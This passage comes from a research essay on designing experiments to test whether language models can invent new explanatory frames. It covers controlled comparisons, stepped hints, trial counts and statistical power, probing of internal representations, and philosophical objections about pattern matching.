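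The closest existing test comes from biology, where researchers record what genes do by choosing terms from a shared list. *FlyAOC* (2026) hid the right term in 124 of 770 verified cases about fruit flies, so that an agent had to choose another term or describe a new one. A team of agents running GPT-5-mini usually found a similar term, such as "heart development" when the hidden term was "adult heart development". Only six of the 49 descriptions it wrote matched a hidden term exactly. The hidden terms are public, so the model may have memorized even those six, and most of the hidden terms probably called for a finer category rather than a new kind of thing. Hiding terms is still a good method, because the agent can always choose an existing term that is nearly right.

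### Comparisons that isolate the cause

If a model fails in the jar world, the cause could be an architectural gap or any of the competing explanations. Telling them apart requires repeating the test and changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | Result against an architectural gap | Result in favour of one |
|---|---|---|
| A hint that the account may be wrong | Success rises sharply | No hint helps unless it states the new frame |
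| The harness, with the same model | Better memory or record-keeping raises success | Success stays near zero in every harness |
| The training, with the same architecture | Training on other worlds helps in new kinds of world | Training helps only in the kinds of world it covered |
| Updating the weights during the task | Notes work as well as updates | Only updates allow the model to find or keep the frame |
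| The architecture, with the same training | All designs do about equally well | One design succeeds where the others fail |
| People instead of models | People fail about as often | People succeed with the same evidence |

Hints should get stronger in steps. The first is a prompt to check whether the model's account still fits, and the next is a suggestion that the jars may not contain anything. The last states the frame outright, to test whether the model can use it. If the model still fails, its failure without hints is weak evidence about frame construction, because it may be unable to do the arithmetic. The harness should not give the frame away either. Alderete and colleagues wrote the idea of a changing rule into a monitor, and a harness that mentioned pairs would similarly supply an idea the model is supposed to come up with itself.

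Existing comparisons disagree about whether the harness affects how agents revise their beliefs. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of their recorded runs and revised a belief in response to a refutation in only 26 per cent. This held across harnesses, even when the agents received nearly complete records of successful runs. But in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), the harness made a difference. An agent that only made plans never stated a belief and later updated it, while an agent whose protocol made it track its hypotheses and the evidence for each changed its mind in both directions on every task.

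The two results may be compatible, because a protocol that requires an agent to state beliefs will produce such statements whether or not the agent revises its beliefs at the right times. The first paper concludes that the faults are "properties of the base model". That doesn't necessarily point to an architectural gap, since a base model is the product of its training as well as its design, and the paper's proposed remedy is to train base models differently.

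The training comparison is the most open to contamination, because a developer could train a model on thousands of jar worlds and end up with one that specializes in them. The training worlds should therefore share the test's format but not its structure. *NewtonBench* came close to this comparison by testing DeepSeek's R1 and V3.

If a model succeeded only when its weights were updated during the task, that would support Sutton's complaint that models cannot learn on the job. It would count against models with fixed weights but not against the network design, since the same network would have succeeded once its weights could change.

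The experiment should also test people, both ordinary adults and scientists, under exactly the same conditions as the model, including the bland prompt and no warning. If one physicist in twenty finds the pairs, a model that finds them in one run out of twenty has not shown any special weakness.

### How many trials it takes

Many of the published differences rest on very few trials. A model with a true success rate of *p* fails 15 independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁵, which falls to 2.5 per cent when *p* is about 22 per cent. The usual 95 per cent interval for a score of 0 out of 15, like the one in Decay World, therefore runs from 0 to about 22 per cent. For the 6 out of 15 in Zhang's other two worlds, it runs from about 16 to 68 per cent.

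Zhang ran only five trials for each model in each world, and rightly calls the results descriptive rather than statistical inference. In the world where force sets speed, Claude passed three trials and Gemini passed one. Two equally good models with four passes between them would differ by at least two passes about half the time.

To compare two groups with true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, an experimenter needs roughly this many trials in each:

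*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *m* is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (80 per cent power). Telling a rate of 40 per cent from one of 10 per cent takes about 32 trials per group, or 38 with a standard correction for small samples. Telling 40 per cent from 30 per cent takes about 356 per group.

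Yang and colleagues' percentages imply 42 runs in each condition. With the apparatus, Astra found and supported the altered law in 7 runs without the hint and 12 with it. If the hint had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise about 30 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence that the hint helped. The gap between 2 successes with neither the hint nor the apparatus and 12 with both would be much less likely to arise by chance.

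These calculations assume independent trials, but repeated runs in the same world are not independent, because a world that is hard in one run will probably be hard in the next. If an experimenter does four runs in each of eight worlds, and results within a world have a correlation of 0.5, the 32 runs provide only as much information as 32/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 13, independent runs. One run in each of 32 different worlds would be much better.

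### Looking for the new structure inside the model

A model that fails may never have formed the new structure, or it may have formed it and not used it. Researchers can sometimes tell these apart by examining the network's internal activity. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned ordinary words to the points of a hidden grid, then showed models a long list of words produced by wandering from each point to a neighbouring one. As the list grew, the internal activity for words that were neighbours on the grid became more alike, so the models had in effect learned a layout that appeared nowhere in their training.

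The models were poor at using this representation. Lepori and colleagues gave them examples that paired each word with the one two steps away, then asked for the partner of a new word. On a four-by-four grid, the open models they tested were right about 40 per cent of the time. Some exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The best commercial reasoning models sometimes succeeded but were not reliable either. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" when researchers can read it from a network that does not use it.

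A later experiment made the map useful without changing any weights. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 worked examples before the question, each with the words in different places. Performance improved in nine models from seven families. To find out why, they trained a probe, a small program that reads the map from the network's activity. The probe read the map equally well however many examples came first, so the examples had not helped the models form it.

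The researchers then erased the map from the activity and, as a control, erased an unrelated part of the same size. Erasing the map did more damage relative to the control when the model had seen worked examples, so the model was relying on the map more. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that the examples also helped in other ways, such as by letting models eliminate candidates. Even so, what looked like a missing ability was clearly partly a failure of elicitation. The result doesn't show that the models built a new frame, because grids are familiar and the models only had to work out which word went where.

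The same task can be used to compare architectures. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives identical word lists to standard networks and to looped ones, which run the same layers several times. A similar comparison using the jars would bear directly on the explanatory claim.

However, *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that a probe may succeed because of its own capacity to fit the data, whatever the network represents. With the jars, even a very simple probe could mislead. The amount shared by A and B is half of A + B − C, so the probe could calculate it from the three gauge readings even if the network had never represented pairs. Erasing the pair amounts would not help either, because it would erase the readings too.

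In that experiment, the model's predictions for new jars would therefore be better evidence than its internal activity. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue more generally that researchers should combine internal methods with tests of behaviour in many contexts, partly because a probe looks only for the concepts researchers choose. In networks trained on Othello, researchers got very different results when they labelled the squares "black" and "white" than when they labelled them "mine" and "yours". A probe for pairs might likewise miss a correct account that the model had built from another concept. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) adds that internal methods interpret the model, not the world, so they cannot establish that a new frame is true.

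### If every success is only a more abstract pattern

Even if a model passes every version of the jar test, a critic can say that it matched an abstract pattern it had learned from physics or accounting, such as "a quantity may belong to a relation". This objection is hard to answer because it may well be true, but it would be equally true of a person who solved the puzzle.

Several philosophers think this way of arguing confuses different kinds of description. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system cannot have some mental capacity because its operations are merely statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski (2024) accepts that developers train models to predict the next token, but argues that this fact alone does not answer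 straightforward questions about the models.

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. "Pattern matching" describes the problem a model is trained to solve but gives almost no information about the procedure. Kelly compares it to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river runs where it does.

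Experiments can also investigate the procedure a model uses. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model copies recent word pairs or works out the whole layout when it reads a list like the one Lepori and colleagues used. They mixed lists from two layouts and found that the network represented both layouts at once, in separate parts of its activity. When they transplanted activity from another run into the late layers, the model almost completely took on that run's preference for one layout. They conclude that copying and inference probably operate side by side. If so, it is a mistake to ask which of the two the model is doing, at least for this task.

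None of this proves that models can construct frames. But the objection that whatever a model finds must have been a pattern is compatible with any result. It becomes testable when the critic says which patterns are too abstract for a model to find. For example, a critic might claim that a model can assign a quantity to pairs, because physicists do, but never to groups of three.

Defenders of the models can similarly blame any failure on the prompt. To be falsifiable, the hypothesis must therefore specify in advance the models, the kinds of world, the amount of help and the rate that counts as success. For example, it could be that no language model with fixed weights will find the right frame in more than 5 per cent of jar worlds, using any of ten agreed harnesses and any hint that doesn't mention relations between jars. It should also include the predictions that the same models will usually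 succeed when the prompt states the frame, and that people will often succeed when it doesn't.

The experimenter would pick the best of the ten harnesses in a trial round. Its trial score would be partly luck, so the experimenter would then run it once in each of 60 new worlds. If its true success rate were 5 per cent, the chance of eight or more successes would be only about 1 per cent, so that result would refute the hypothesis. No successes would put the true rate below about 6 per cent. That would be strong evidence that these models lack the ability, but not that their architecture is the reason.
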